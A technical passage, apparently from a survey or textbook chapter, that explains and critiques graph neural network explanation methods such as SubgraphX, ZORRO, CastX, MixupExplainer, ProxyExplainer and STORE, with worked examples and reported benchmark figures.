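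For example, a search runs on a graph with six nodes, with a limit of four nodes per leaf and $\lambda=5$. It has made four passes and is choosing among three moves at the root.

| Move | Visits | Mean reward | Score $R$ | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune node 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Prune node 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Prune node 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

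Pruning node 1 has the best record, but the search prunes node 2 because it has tried that move only once. Five nodes remain, so it applies the same rule again and prunes, say, node 6. This gives a four-node leaf with a score of 0.45. Both moves on the path then gain one visit and 0.45 in total reward:

$$C(a)\leftarrow C(a)+1,\qquad W(a)\leftarrow W(a)+0.45$$

The mean reward for pruning node 2 rises from 0.30 to 0.375. On the next pass, the second term happens to be 1.12 for all three moves, so the search returns to node 1, which has the highest mean.

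Yuan and colleagues ran 20 passes per explanation and reported the highest-scoring leaf, so the search chose among at most 20 leaves. To save time, it also considered only 12 moves at each position, which pruned either the nodes with the fewest edges or those with the most.

### The Shapley value as a score

The simplest score for a subgraph would be the GNN's prediction when it receives that subgraph alone. Yuan and colleagues reject this because it misses interactions with the rest of the graph. They use the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The candidate subgraph $S$ is one player, every node outside it is another, and the winnings are the probability $f$ that the GNN gives to the predicted class. The value of $S$ is its average contribution to every possible coalition $T$ of the other players:

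$$\phi(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq P\setminus\{S\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|P|-|T|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big[f(T\cup\{S\})-f(T)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all players. The fraction is the probability that the members of $T$, and nobody else, come before $S$ when the players line up in random order.

With two other nodes, $a$ and $b$, there are four coalitions.

| Coalition $T$ | $f(T)$ | $f$ with $S$ added | Contribution of $S$ | Weight |
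|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1/6 |
| $b$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 0.45. It accounts for $S$ contributing more when $a$ is present, which a single run on $S$ alone would not measure.

The number of coalitions doubles with every extra node, so SubgraphX makes two approximations. The first limits the players to nodes within $L$ steps of $S$, where $L$ is the number of layers in the GNN. Yuan and colleagues argue that a subgraph interacts mostly with these nodes, but more distant nodes can still matter. In a three-layer network, two nodes six steps apart can both send messages to the node halfway between them, and a whole-graph classifier combines all the nodes at the end. SubgraphX also treats the excluded nodes as absent from every coalition instead of leaving them in their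 original state.

The second approximation averages the contribution of $S$ over 100 randomly sampled coalitions. The pseudocode does not specify how to draw them, although the method affects the result. If each coalition consists of the players who come before $S$ in a random order, the samples follow the Shapley weights and the expected value is 0.45. Drawing the four coalitions with equal probability would give 0.475. With the Shapley weights, 100 samples leave a standard error of about 0.011 in this example, so SubgraphX could not reliably rank two candidates whose values differ by 0.01.

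### An artefact in one coalition

Suppose $f(a,b)=0.5$ is an artefact. The GNN does not respond to $a$ or $b$ separately, and it responds to the pair only because removing $S$ has left a graph unlike any in its training data. Without the artefact, the output would be 0.2. The contribution of $S$ to that coalition would then be 0.7 instead of 0.4, and its Shapley value 0.55 instead of 0.45. If another candidate had a Shapley value of 0.50, the artefact would cause SubgraphX to choose that candidate over $S$.

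The players' Shapley values add up to the difference in value between the full graph and the empty coalition, which is 0.7 here. The 0.1 that $S$ loses therefore goes to the other two players.

| Player | Value with the artefact | Value without it |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| $a$ | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $b$ | 0.05 | 0 |

Without the artefact, adding $b$ never changes the output. Its value of 0.05 is due entirely to introduced evidence.

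Yuan and colleagues write that the four axioms behind the Shapley value can guarantee correct and fair explanations. One of these axioms is that the values add up in this way. But the axioms guarantee only that the GNN's outputs are divided fairly, not that those outputs are free of artefacts. Drawing more samples would not help, because the estimate would settle at 0.45, not 0.55.

The example uses eight different inputs to the GNN, and only the one with all three players present is the original graph. In a larger graph, a random coalition can consist of nodes scattered far apart. The search considers only connected subgraphs, but its scores depend on many disconnected coalitions. Discrete selection therefore removes fractional edges but not introduced evidence. How unnatural the coalitions are depends on how SubgraphX handles absent nodes.

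### Blank nodes instead of missing ones

SubgraphX deletes nodes during the search to produce candidate subgraphs. To score a candidate, it keeps every node and edge of the input graph and sets the features of nodes outside the candidate to zero. For a node prediction, the target node always keeps its features. Yuan and colleagues chose this scoring approach because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes, for which they cite Schlichtkrull and colleagues' paper on GraphMask.

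Keeping the edges avoids some of the problems with deletion. The degrees stay the same, so the message weights in a graph convolutional network do too, and a ring of atoms does not turn into a chain. But the zeros can themselves be new to the model. In two of the five datasets that Yuan and colleagues used, BA-2motifs and BA-Shapes, every node has a feature vector of all 1s, so a blank node, with a vector of all 0s, never occurs in training. In a molecule dataset with one column per element, a blank node is an atom that belongs to no element.

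Blanking a node can also change the prediction without changing the graph's structure. Suppose the 1 that each node sends in the earlier six-node cycle is its feature. Blanking one node then raises the probability of "tree" from 0.27 to 0.73, although the graph is still a cycle.

Blank nodes also keep passing messages, so the GNN can use a connection through a node that is supposed to be absent. In a row of three nodes where only the first keeps its features, the middle node receives a message from the first in one round and can pass it to the third in the next. If a GNN responded only to the number of edges, every coalition would give the same output and every subgraph would score 0, even though the structure fully determined the prediction.

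Finally, as with a soft mask, SubgraphX reports a different graph from the one it scored. Suppose a classifier averages the node representations, and an explanation keeps 5 of 25 nodes, each with a value of 1. If the other 20 nodes are blank and end with a value of 0, the average is 0.2. If the GNN receives only the five nodes and their values stay the same, the average is 1.

### The 2021 experiments

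Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on six trained GNNs, each with three layers.

| Dataset | Graphs | GNN | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 molecules | graph convolutional network | 0.92 |
| MUTAG | 188 molecules | graph isomorphism network | 1.00 |
| BBBP | 2,039 molecules | graph convolutional network | 0.863 |
| Graph-SST2 | 70,042 sentences | graph attention network | 0.881 |
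| BA-2motifs | 1,000 synthetic graphs | graph convolutional network | 0.99 |
| BA-Shapes | 1 synthetic graph | graph convolutional network | 0.957 |

The labels in BBBP indicate whether a compound can pass from the blood into the brain. Each example in Graph-SST2 is a sentence represented as a graph of words and labeled positive or negative.

The main measure was fidelity, defined as the average drop in the predicted probability after setting the features of the explanation's nodes to zero. Larger explanations tend to cause larger drops, so Yuan and colleagues compared methods at similar sparsity, the share of nodes left out of the explanation. SubgraphX had clearly higher fidelity than GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and a simpler tree search on five of the six GNNs. On BA-Shapes, PGExplainer did slightly better. SubgraphX's own score also sets node features to zero, which gives it an advantage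 on this test over explainers that weaken edges.

The simpler tree search scored each subgraph by running the GNN on it directly. In the MUTAG examples, it found the key structures but included several extra edges, which suggests that scoring with the Shapley value improves the explanations beyond what the search achieves alone.

Yuan and colleagues also measured the average time per explanation for 50 molecules from BBBP, with an average of about 25 atoms.

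| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values within $L$ steps | over 10 hours | not available |
| Tree search with samples from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

The SubgraphX paper describes the method's fidelity as 300% higher than that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but the figures show it is about three times as high, or roughly 200% higher. The paper also credits its approximations with making SubgraphX 11 times faster than a version that samples from all nodes. But the all-node version drew 1,000 samples per subgraph and SubgraphX drew 100, which could account for nearly all of the difference. Restricting the players to nearby nodes may still help indirectly if it reduces the number of samples needed.

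Which nodes are pruned first also affects speed and quality. Pruning the nodes with the fewest edges first took 107.24 seconds per molecule and gave a fidelity of 0.661, while starting with those that have the most took 21.52 seconds and gave 0.610. Removing a well-connected atom can split a molecule and discard a large piece at once, so the search reaches a leaf sooner but may throw away the best subgraph. These explanations could contain up to 14 atoms, more than half of an average molecule, so the high fidelity does not mean that SubgraphX found a small decisive group.

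The visual examples are harder to judge. SubgraphX's explanations look tidier than the scattered edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but SubgraphX is designed to return only connected subgraphs. If a prediction depended on two NO₂ groups at opposite ends of a molecule, SubgraphX would have to include the atoms between them or leave one group out. Yuan and colleagues count it as a success when SubgraphX highlights carbon rings on MUTAG, but Luo and colleagues treat highlighting these rings as an error on the larger mutagenicity dataset.

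### ZORRO and sampled replacements

Greedy methods avoid most of the computation of a tree search by building a single explanation step by step and never going back. *Zorro* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) introduced ZORRO, which selects a set of nodes and a set of features. It keeps the chosen features of the chosen nodes and replaces all other feature values, but leaves the edges unchanged.

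Funke and colleagues give a reason not to replace features with zeros. Suppose a GNN assigns label 1 when the features of four nodes add up to at least 0. If every feature is set to 0, the sum is 0 and the label stays at 1, so an empty explanation appears sufficient. Yet changing one of those zeros to −1 changes the label. They also note that 0 may have a special meaning in a dataset or may not be a permitted value.

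ZORRO instead draws each replacement at random from the values the same feature takes elsewhere in the dataset. It combines original and replacement values in the same way as GNNExplainer's feature mask, except that ZORRO's mask contains only 0s and 1s. ZORRO scores an explanation by the share of 100 random draws for which the GNN still predicts the original label. It starts with the single best node or feature. At each later step, it tries the ten most promising remaining nodes and the ten most promising remaining features, and adds whichever one gives the highest score. It stops when the score reaches a threshold such as 0.85 or 0.98.

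Experiments on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, whose nodes are scientific papers, show how much the replacement values matter. When every feature was set to zero, the GNNs still gave the original label to between 8% and 50% of the test nodes, depending on the dataset and architecture. For a graph convolutional network on Cora, GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the label in 89% of cases with zero replacements but only 71% with random ones. ZORRO with the stricter threshold preserved it in 100% of cases with zeros and 97% with random values. Its high score with random values is expected, because it had optimised that measure directly.

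ZORRO's random replacements are a better reason to trust it than its discrete masks, which Yuan and colleagues credit in their survey, because a result that holds for 98% of draws cannot depend on one lucky value. But ZORRO draws each feature separately, so it can produce nodes that never occur in the data, as GNNExplainer's sampling can. If such nodes consistently pushed the GNN towards one class, ZORRO would need little other evidence to explain a prediction of that class.

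The greedy search can also get stuck. If two nodes affect the prediction only together, adding just one does not improve the score, so the score gives ZORRO no basis for choosing either. Funke and colleagues observed cases where no single addition raised the score. They reduced the problem by ranking the candidates at the start, testing each node with all features available and each feature with all nodes.

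A prediction can also have more than one sufficient explanation. When Funke and colleagues removed ZORRO's first explanation and searched again, about half of the 300 nodes they tested had between 2 and 10 explanations with no feature entries in common. Reporting just one can give the impression that the GNN relied on it alone.

SubgraphX was so slow that Funke and colleagues ran it only on the synthetic BA-Community graph. It took 4,895 seconds per node on average, while ZORRO took 7 to 15 seconds. Of the nodes that SubgraphX reported, 72% belonged to the planted motif, compared with 90% to 95% for ZORRO. These percentages are weak evidence about faithfulness, because a plain gradient method reached 94% on a GNN that had trained for only one epoch and still had essentially random weights.

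### Causal Screening and the smallest graphs

Causal Screening selects edges instead of nodes and features. It starts with no edges and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of the original prediction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, write the effect of adding edge $e$ to the edges already chosen, $G_{k-1}$, as

$$A(e\mid G_{k-1})=p(\hat y\mid G)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid G_{k-1}\cup\{e\})}{p(\hat y\mid G_{k-1})}$$

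The factor $p(\hat y\mid G)$ is the GNN's original confidence and is the same for every edge, so it does not affect which edge is selected. Selecting six edges from a graph with 30 takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 + 25 = 165 tests. SubgraphX runs the GNN 200 times to score a single candidate.

The method measures each edge's effect given the edges already chosen, so it can detect parts that work together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a GNN gives a molecule's first nitrogen–oxygen bond a 0.72 probability of being mutagenic, and adding the second such bond raises this to 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond gets 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raises it only to 0.35.

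Causal Screening's main weakness is that it makes its first choices on the graphs that differ most from the training data, and every later choice builds on them. The value of 0.72, for example, is the GNN's prediction for a graph with one bond, although the GNN was trained on molecules with about 30. Causal Screening can also miss two edges that matter only as a pair, for the same reason ZORRO can.

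Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these small subgraphs can have unusual sizes and degrees, or break rules that the original graphs obey, and that this can make the estimated effects unreliable. Their explainer, RC-Explainer, trains a neural network to choose edges one at a time, with a reward for each edge's effect and a bonus if the subgraph gets the original label. On the larger mutagenicity dataset, the GNN gave the original label to 98.6% of RC-Explainer's explanations when they contained only 10% of the edges (about four bonds in an average molecule), compared with 67.4% for PGExplainer and 60.7% for GNNExplainer. RC-Explainer is therefore good at finding fragments that produce the original label, as its reward encourages, but this does not show that the GNN used those fragments in the full molecule.

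They also report two failures on graphs that describe photographs. In one, the explainer first chose the relation "surfboard on water", which almost recovered the prediction "surfing". When allowed more edges, it added "footprint on sand", which was not connected to the first relation. Accuracy on this dataset dropped sharply as the explanations grew from 10% to 20% of the edges. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to disconnected additions like this one, but they did not test the cause separately. *GISExplainer* (2024) prevents such additions by considering only edges that touch the subgraph chosen so far, but its first steps still use very small graphs.

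Deleting one edge at a time from the full graph keeps the input much closer to the training data. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) uses this method and measures an edge's contribution by the change in the GNN's error. Lin, Lan and Li note that the contributions are not independent, so this test has the weakness described earlier for two interchangeable edges.

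### CastX and tests on many variants

In *CastX*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to measuring an edge's effect on only one graph, because the result may depend on accidental details of that graph. In their example, removing a carbon–carbon bond from one mutagenic molecule has an apparent effect of 0.35, but the average effect over a cohort of similar graphs is 0.03.

CastX creates this cohort by randomly adding and removing edges in the original graph while trying to preserve its connectivity and degree distribution. It then removes the edge in question from every variant and averages the effects. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning uses these averages to prune edges from the full graph one at a time.

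A permutation test then decides which of the remaining edges to keep. For each edge, CastX does the following:

1. It calculates a score for every variant with the edge and without it.
2. It takes the difference between the two group averages.
3. It pools the scores, splits them at random into two equal groups, and calculates the difference again. It repeats this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the original one. CastX keeps the edge if this is below 0.1.

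Suppose three variants score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 with the edge and 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 without it. The mean difference is 0.30. Of the 20 ways to split six scores into two groups of three, only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference that large, so the exact p-value is 0.1. No edge can pass with only three variants, so CastX would discard this one even though removing it lowered every score. Yu and colleagues tried cohorts of up to 30 variants. The threshold is also lenient, since about three of 30 edges with no effect would still pass by chance.

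Averaging reduces random variation, but only up to a point. If each effect has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and any two effects have a correlation of $\rho$, Yu and colleagues show that the average over $n$ variants has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho\sigma^2$$

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.55\sigma^2$, and adding more variants could not bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$. Variants of the same graph probably respond in similar ways, so the correlation may be high.

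Averaging also does not remove an artefact that occurs in every variant. If deleting a bond always leaves two atoms with too few connections, and this always changes the GNN's output, the average includes that change and it can be significant in the permutation test. The p-value indicates whether deleting the edge reliably changes the output, but not why. The variants may also introduce artefacts of their own, since randomly adding bonds to a molecule can produce one that could not exist.

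Yu and colleagues compared CastX with a version that uses only the original graph. They kept between 10% and 100% of the edges, measured how often the GNN still gave the original label, and summarised the results as an area under the curve.

| Dataset | One graph | Cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Visual Genome | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The cohort did better on all three datasets, but only by 0.02 or 0.03, and the averages over five runs are reported without standard deviations. It had a larger effect on the explanations for different classes, which became less alike. On Mutagenicity, the correlation between them fell from 0.30 to 0.16.

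The comparison did not include SubgraphX. SubgraphX also uses only one original graph, but it averages each subgraph's contribution over many coalitions, so the objection to relying on a single edit applies less to it than to Causal Screening.

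## Edited graphs outside the training distribution, and attempts to correct for them

Several methods try to reduce the distribution shift between a GNN's training graphs and the edited graphs that an explainer gives it, instead of averaging over many variants of a graph. An edited graph can differ from the training graphs in five main ways.

| Property | Original graph | Edited graph |
|---|---|---|
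| Size | a molecule in the larger MUTAG dataset, with about 31 bonds on average | an NO₂ group on its own, with 2 bonds |
| Degree | a carbon atom in cyclohexane, with four bonds | the same atom after a deletion, with three |
| Edge weights | 0 or 1 | any value in between |
| Connectivity | a ring of six nodes | three separate pairs |
| Chemical validity | an atom of one element | an atom coded as both carbon and nitrogen |

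In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in size by comparing the NO₂ group with the whole molecule. They write that the molecules usually contain hundreds of edges, but the actual number is far lower.

These differences do not always occur together, since soft masks change the weights while discrete masks can shrink the graph or break it up, so a remedy can correct one difference without correcting another.

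### What test accuracy leaves open

A GNN's test accuracy describes its behaviour only on graphs like those in its training data. The earlier tree-or-cycle classifier added up $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-\deg(v))$ over all the nodes. A second classifier could use the largest of these values instead of the sum:

$$P(\text{tree})=\sigma\Big(2\max_v \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2-\deg(v)\big)-1\Big)$$

Both classifiers label every tree and every cycle correctly, and both give a 0.27 probability of "tree" to any cycle and 0.73 to any row of nodes. But when every edge of the six-node cycle has a weight of 0.9, the classifier that uses the sum gives it a 0.55 probability and labels it a tree, while the one that uses the maximum gives it 0.35 and still labels it a cycle. No accuracy test on ordinary trees and cycles could have predicted which classifier would change its label.

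The slope of the output can be just as arbitrary. Suppose the score for the predicted label depends on the weight $w$ of one edge as

$$s(w)=-w+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w-0.6)$$

The score is 0 without the edge and 1 with it, so on ordinary graphs the edge supports the label. At $w=0.5$, however, the slope is −1, so an explainer that starts there will lower the weight to raise the score and end up dropping an edge it should have kept. Training did not constrain this slope, because the training graphs contain no edges with fractional weights.

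Chen and colleagues, who introduced the STORE method in a 2025 paper on surrogate models, argue that soft masks cause this kind of unreliable gradient. They infer this from changes in the GNN's accuracy and do not measure the gradients.

### Measurements of the shift

To test accuracy, Chen and colleagues trained a graph convolutional network on BA-2motifs, then gave one weight to all the motif edges and another to all the remaining edges. Accuracy stayed high only when both weights were near 1. In one example, the network misclassified a graph with motif edges weighted at 0.9 and the others at 0.3, although a mask with those values is close to the ideal explanation.

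*MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) measured the shift inside the GNN by comparing the final-layer representation of each original graph with that of its correct explanation alone. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The averages ranged from 0.483 on BA-Community to 0.962 on Tree-Cycles, with 0.775 on MUTAG. These figures are hard to judge without knowing the similarity between two ordinary graphs. The measure also depends on the GNN under test, so it can miss differences that the GNN is insensitive to, as with the meaningless graphs in *GIN-Graph*.

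In their proxy-graph paper, Chen and colleagues compare whole collections of graphs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 when they are identical. They add up the distances for node degrees, clustering and the graph's spectrum, a set of numbers that summarises its overall structure.

| Collection compared with the original graphs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane-Carbonyl |
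|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 1.032 | 1.147 | 1.479 |
| PGExplainer's explanations | 0.813 | 0.558 | 1.123 |
| ProxyExplainer's stand-in graphs | 0.317 | 0.341 | 0.237 |

The correct explanations are further from the original graphs than PGExplainer's are. An explainer that finds the correct explanation may therefore be testing it on the kind of graph where the GNN's output is least reliable. The distances measure only graph structure, so a collection of chemically impossible molecules could still score well.

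### Borrowing context from another graph

MixupExplainer changes the graph on which GNNExplainer or PGExplainer tests its mask. Instead of testing the selected part alone, it surrounds that part with material from another graph:

1. The explainer produces a mask $M_a$ for the graph it is explaining, $G_a$.
2. MixupExplainer draws another graph, $G_b$, at random from the dataset, and the same explainer produces a mask $M_b$ for it.
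3. It combines the selected part of $G_a$ with the unselected part of $G_b$. In the default version, the combined mask is $M_a+(A_b-M_b)$, where $A_b$ is the adjacency matrix of $G_b$.
4. If the graphs have different nodes, it places the two parts side by side and joins them with a few random edges.
5. It runs the GNN on the result and adjusts the explainer so that the prediction matches the label of $G_a$.

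Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets. The table gives the average similarity to the original graph and the AUC for separating the correct edges from the rest.

| Dataset | Similarity, correct explanation alone | Similarity, mixed graph | GNNExplainer AUC, before and after | PGExplainer AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.574 | 0.940 | 0.884, 0.890 | 0.999, 0.999 |
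| BA-Community | 0.483 | 0.644 | 0.682, 0.788 | 0.829, 0.955 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.683, 0.690 | 0.762, 0.774 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.379, 0.501 | 0.679, 0.712 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.579 | 0.901 | 0.660, 0.869 | 0.679, 0.920 |
| MUTAG | 0.775 | 0.852 | 0.539, 0.612 | 0.843, 0.871 |

Mixing never lowered the AUC, and it raised PGExplainer's AUC on BA-2motifs by 35.5%. GNNExplainer's 32.2% gain on Tree-Grid is less impressive because it only brought the AUC up to that of random guessing.

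Zhang and colleagues report that gains in AUC correlate strongly with gains in similarity, and they attribute the better explanations to the smaller distribution shift. The averages in the table support this only weakly. Across the six datasets, the correlation between the rise in cosine similarity and the rise in AUC is about 0.34 for GNNExplainer and 0.38 for PGExplainer. BA-Shapes had the largest rise in similarity but almost no change in AUC, partly because PGExplainer had no room to improve.

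The mixed graphs are also less natural than their similarity scores suggest. They keep the nodes of both original graphs, so a mixed graph from BA-2motifs has about 50 nodes, while the training graphs average 25. They still contain fractional edges, because an edge with a mask value of 0.8 in $G_b$ enters the mixed graph with a weight of 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues offer a proof that mixing removes the shift, but the proof assumes that the explainer has already found the correct explanations and that explanations and backgrounds occur independently. Chen and colleagues object in the proxy-graph paper that this independence may not hold in real graphs. In their tests, MixupExplainer scored 0.611 on Benzene, a dataset about benzene rings in molecules, while PGExplainer scored 0.793. They suggest that MixupExplainer scored lower because of the independence assumption.

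The borrowed material can also introduce evidence. Zhang and colleagues assume that it carries no information about the label, because they choose $G_b$ without looking at its label. This random choice makes $G_b$ unrelated to the label of $G_a$, but the GNN can still respond to what $G_b$ contains. Early in the search, mask values are near 0.5, so the motif of $G_b$ enters the mixed graph at about half weight. The classes in BA-2motifs are balanced, so about half of these motifs belong to the other class, and over many draws they act as noise. If 90% of the graphs belonged to one class, the borrowed motifs would repeatedly push the prediction towards that class.

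### Generating a stand-in graph

ProxyExplainer builds the context from the same graph rather than from another graph. It divides the graph into the selected part and the remainder, then passes each through its own autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The autoencoder for the remainder is variational, meaning that it adds randomness to the compressed version so that each reconstruction is different. ProxyExplainer adds the two reconstructions and runs the GNN on the resulting proxy graph.

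The explainer has the same design as PGExplainer. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to reproduce the edges and non-edges of the original graph, and the explainer, which learns to select a small part of the graph whose stand-in has the original label.

The selected part and the remainder always add up to the original graph, so if the generator reproduced both perfectly, the stand-in would be the original graph whatever the explainer had selected. The GNN would then always give its original prediction, and the explainer would learn nothing about which edges mattered.

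The method therefore depends on the generator losing label information from the remainder while keeping it in the selected part. Chen and colleagues state a similar condition, that the stand-in should carry as much label information as the selected part, but they build it into the generator's design instead of enforcing it with a loss term. Information can then leak in from the remainder, or from the generator itself, which has learned what typical graphs look like. For example, a generator trained mostly on mutagenic molecules might complete an uninformative fragment with an NO₂ group.

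In the 2024 experiments, ProxyExplainer had the highest AUC on all six datasets. Its lead over the best competitor averaged 10.6% on the four molecule datasets and 7.5% on the two synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues later tested it for the STORE paper and got much weaker results.

| Dataset | PGExplainer, 2024 | Mixup-Explainer, 2024 | Proxy-Explainer, 2024 | PGExplainer, 2025 | Mixup-Explainer, 2025 | Proxy-Explainer, 2025 |
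|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.977 | 0.533 | 0.799 | 0.614 |
| Benzene | 0.793 | 0.611 | 0.845 | 0.541 | 0.555 | 0.584 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.660 | 0.811 | 0.934 | 0.778 | 0.444 | 0.678 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.664 | 0.718 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.734 | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.672 | 0.847 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.744 | 0.779 | 0.890 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.665 |

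On average, neither remedy did noticeably better than PGExplainer in the 2025 test. Each helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

The main known difference is that the 2025 test trained a new GNN for each of its ten runs. The 2024 runs evidently shared one GNN per dataset, because a gradient method with no randomness of its own had a standard deviation of 0.000 on all six datasets. For ProxyExplainer on MUTAG, the standard deviation rose from 0.009 to 0.232. The earlier result may therefore hold for one GNN and fail for another with the same architecture. A hostile reimplementation is unlikely, since the two papers share three authors, including the first.

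### Retraining the model

STORE leaves the soft mask as it is and changes the model that judges it. It trains a surrogate, a second GNN that can handle fractional edges, and explains the surrogate instead of the original:

1. STORE trains an explainer on the original GNN and marks the highest-ranked 90% of edges in each graph as important.
2. It makes a copy of each graph with random edge weights. Important edges draw their weights from a bell curve with a higher mean than the curve for the other edges.
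3. It trains the surrogate on both the original graphs and the weighted copies.
4. It trains a new explainer on the surrogate and repeats the process, marking 70% of the edges in the second round and 50% in the third.

The two curves overlap so little that the weight sampled for an important edge has only a 0.1% chance of being lower than the weight sampled for an unimportant one. If the means are 0.5 apart, for example, they fall near 0.75 and 0.25, and the standard deviation must be about 0.11.

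Chen and colleagues tested STORE with five explainers, five datasets and two GNN architectures. The average AUC rose in 46 of the 50 comparisons. PGExplainer's average AUC on MUTAG rose from 0.533 to 0.774, but many gains were small compared with the variation between runs. For instance, its average on BA-2motifs rose from 0.672 to 0.758, with standard deviations of 0.326 and 0.232.

A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. In it, the surrogate was trained on weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, regardless of which edges the explainer had marked. The scores below are for PGExplainer.

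| Model explained | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GNN | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Surrogate trained on fully random weights | 0.631 | 0.513 | 0.763 |
| Surrogate trained on STORE's weights | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.802 |

Fully random weights make the surrogate familiar with fractional edges, but the average score fell slightly on all three datasets when they were used. This suggests that unfamiliar edge weights were not the main problem. STORE's advantage seems to depend on the information in its weights about which edges the first explainer preferred.

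That makes the procedure partly circular. The first explainer works under the conditions that STORE is meant to correct. The surrogate then learns to recover the label from graphs in which the edges that explainer selected are strong, and the next explainer identifies the edges the surrogate relies on. This process can refine an initial selection that is roughly right, but it may reinforce one that is wrong.

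A higher AUC also does not show that the surrogate works like the original GNN, since AUC measures agreement with the known motif. On MUTAG, the original GNN stayed accurate when the edges of the correct explanation were weak and the other edges were strong. Chen and colleagues suggest it may have relied on irrelevant background structure. A surrogate trained to rely on the motif instead would produce chemically better explanations, but it would hide a fault that users of the original GNN need to know about.

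They compared the two models directly on ordinary graphs.

| Comparison | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, original | 93.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Test accuracy, surrogate | 92.6% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Shared share of explanation edges | 81.9% | 72.6% | 76.3% |

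The surrogate agrees with the original GNN more often than chance, but on MUTAG it gives a different label to about one molecule in five. One reason may be that its loss, as written, uses the datasets' correct labels instead of the original's predictions. The surrogate is therefore trained to give the correct label even when the original gets it wrong.

The last row gives the number of edges that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in either. The meaning of this ratio depends on the size of the explanations. Two random selections of half the edges would score about 33%, while two random selections of 90% would score about 82%.

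The STORE paper also proves that the two models share an explanation if both come close to the lowest possible error and the task has exactly one valid explanation. Neither condition is easy to meet. The GNNs for MUTAG are wrong on more than a fifth of the test molecules, and Funke and colleagues often found several explanations for a single prediction. The proof also links each model to the correct explanation of the task, so it is of little use for a GNN that gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

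Dongsheng Luo, the first author of the PGExplainer paper, also co-wrote the papers on MixupExplainer, ProxyExplainer and STORE, so the evidence for all three remedies comes from closely connected researchers.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit to a graph that changes the GNN's prediction. If the GNN labels a molecule mutagenic, for example, the edit might be removing one bond. The edit is supposed to change the graph's meaning, so introducing new evidence is not a fault in itself. However, it is hard to tell whether an edit really moves the graph into another class or only confuses the GNN.

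A rule that does not depend on the GNN can determine whether an edit changes a graph's true class. Deleting an edge of the six-node cycle makes it a tree by definition, while halving every edge weight leaves its class unchanged. For mutagenic molecules, the equivalent check would be a laboratory test, but researchers usually have to rely on indirect signs, such as chemical validity or similarity to known examples of the new class.

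*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for counterfactuals by deleting edges. It stores an adjustable number for each edge and converts it with a sigmoid into a value between 0 and 1. Each number starts at 1, which gives a value of 0.73, and the method deletes the edge if the value drops below 0.5. The GNN therefore classifies an ordinary subgraph with no fractional edges. While the label stays the same, the loss lowers the probability of that label and penalises deletions. After a fixed number of steps, the method returns the edit that changes the label with the fewest deletions.

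On three synthetic node benchmarks, CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals for most nodes, deleting fewer than three edges on average. Its accuracy was at least 94% when measured against the planted motifs.

Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples, like their explanations, are minimal edits that change a prediction. They distinguish the two by whether the intent is to explain the model or to fool it, but intent does not affect what the search finds. They argue more convincingly that the high accuracy they report is evidence that the edits are informative rather than adversarial.

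This argument works only for changes from "cycle" to "tree", which are real because cutting an edge of a planted cycle destroys the cycle. But the benchmarks define a correct explanation only for nodes in a motif, so the accuracy doesn't measure changes in the opposite direction, including the false change from tree to cycle that the D4Explainer paper described.

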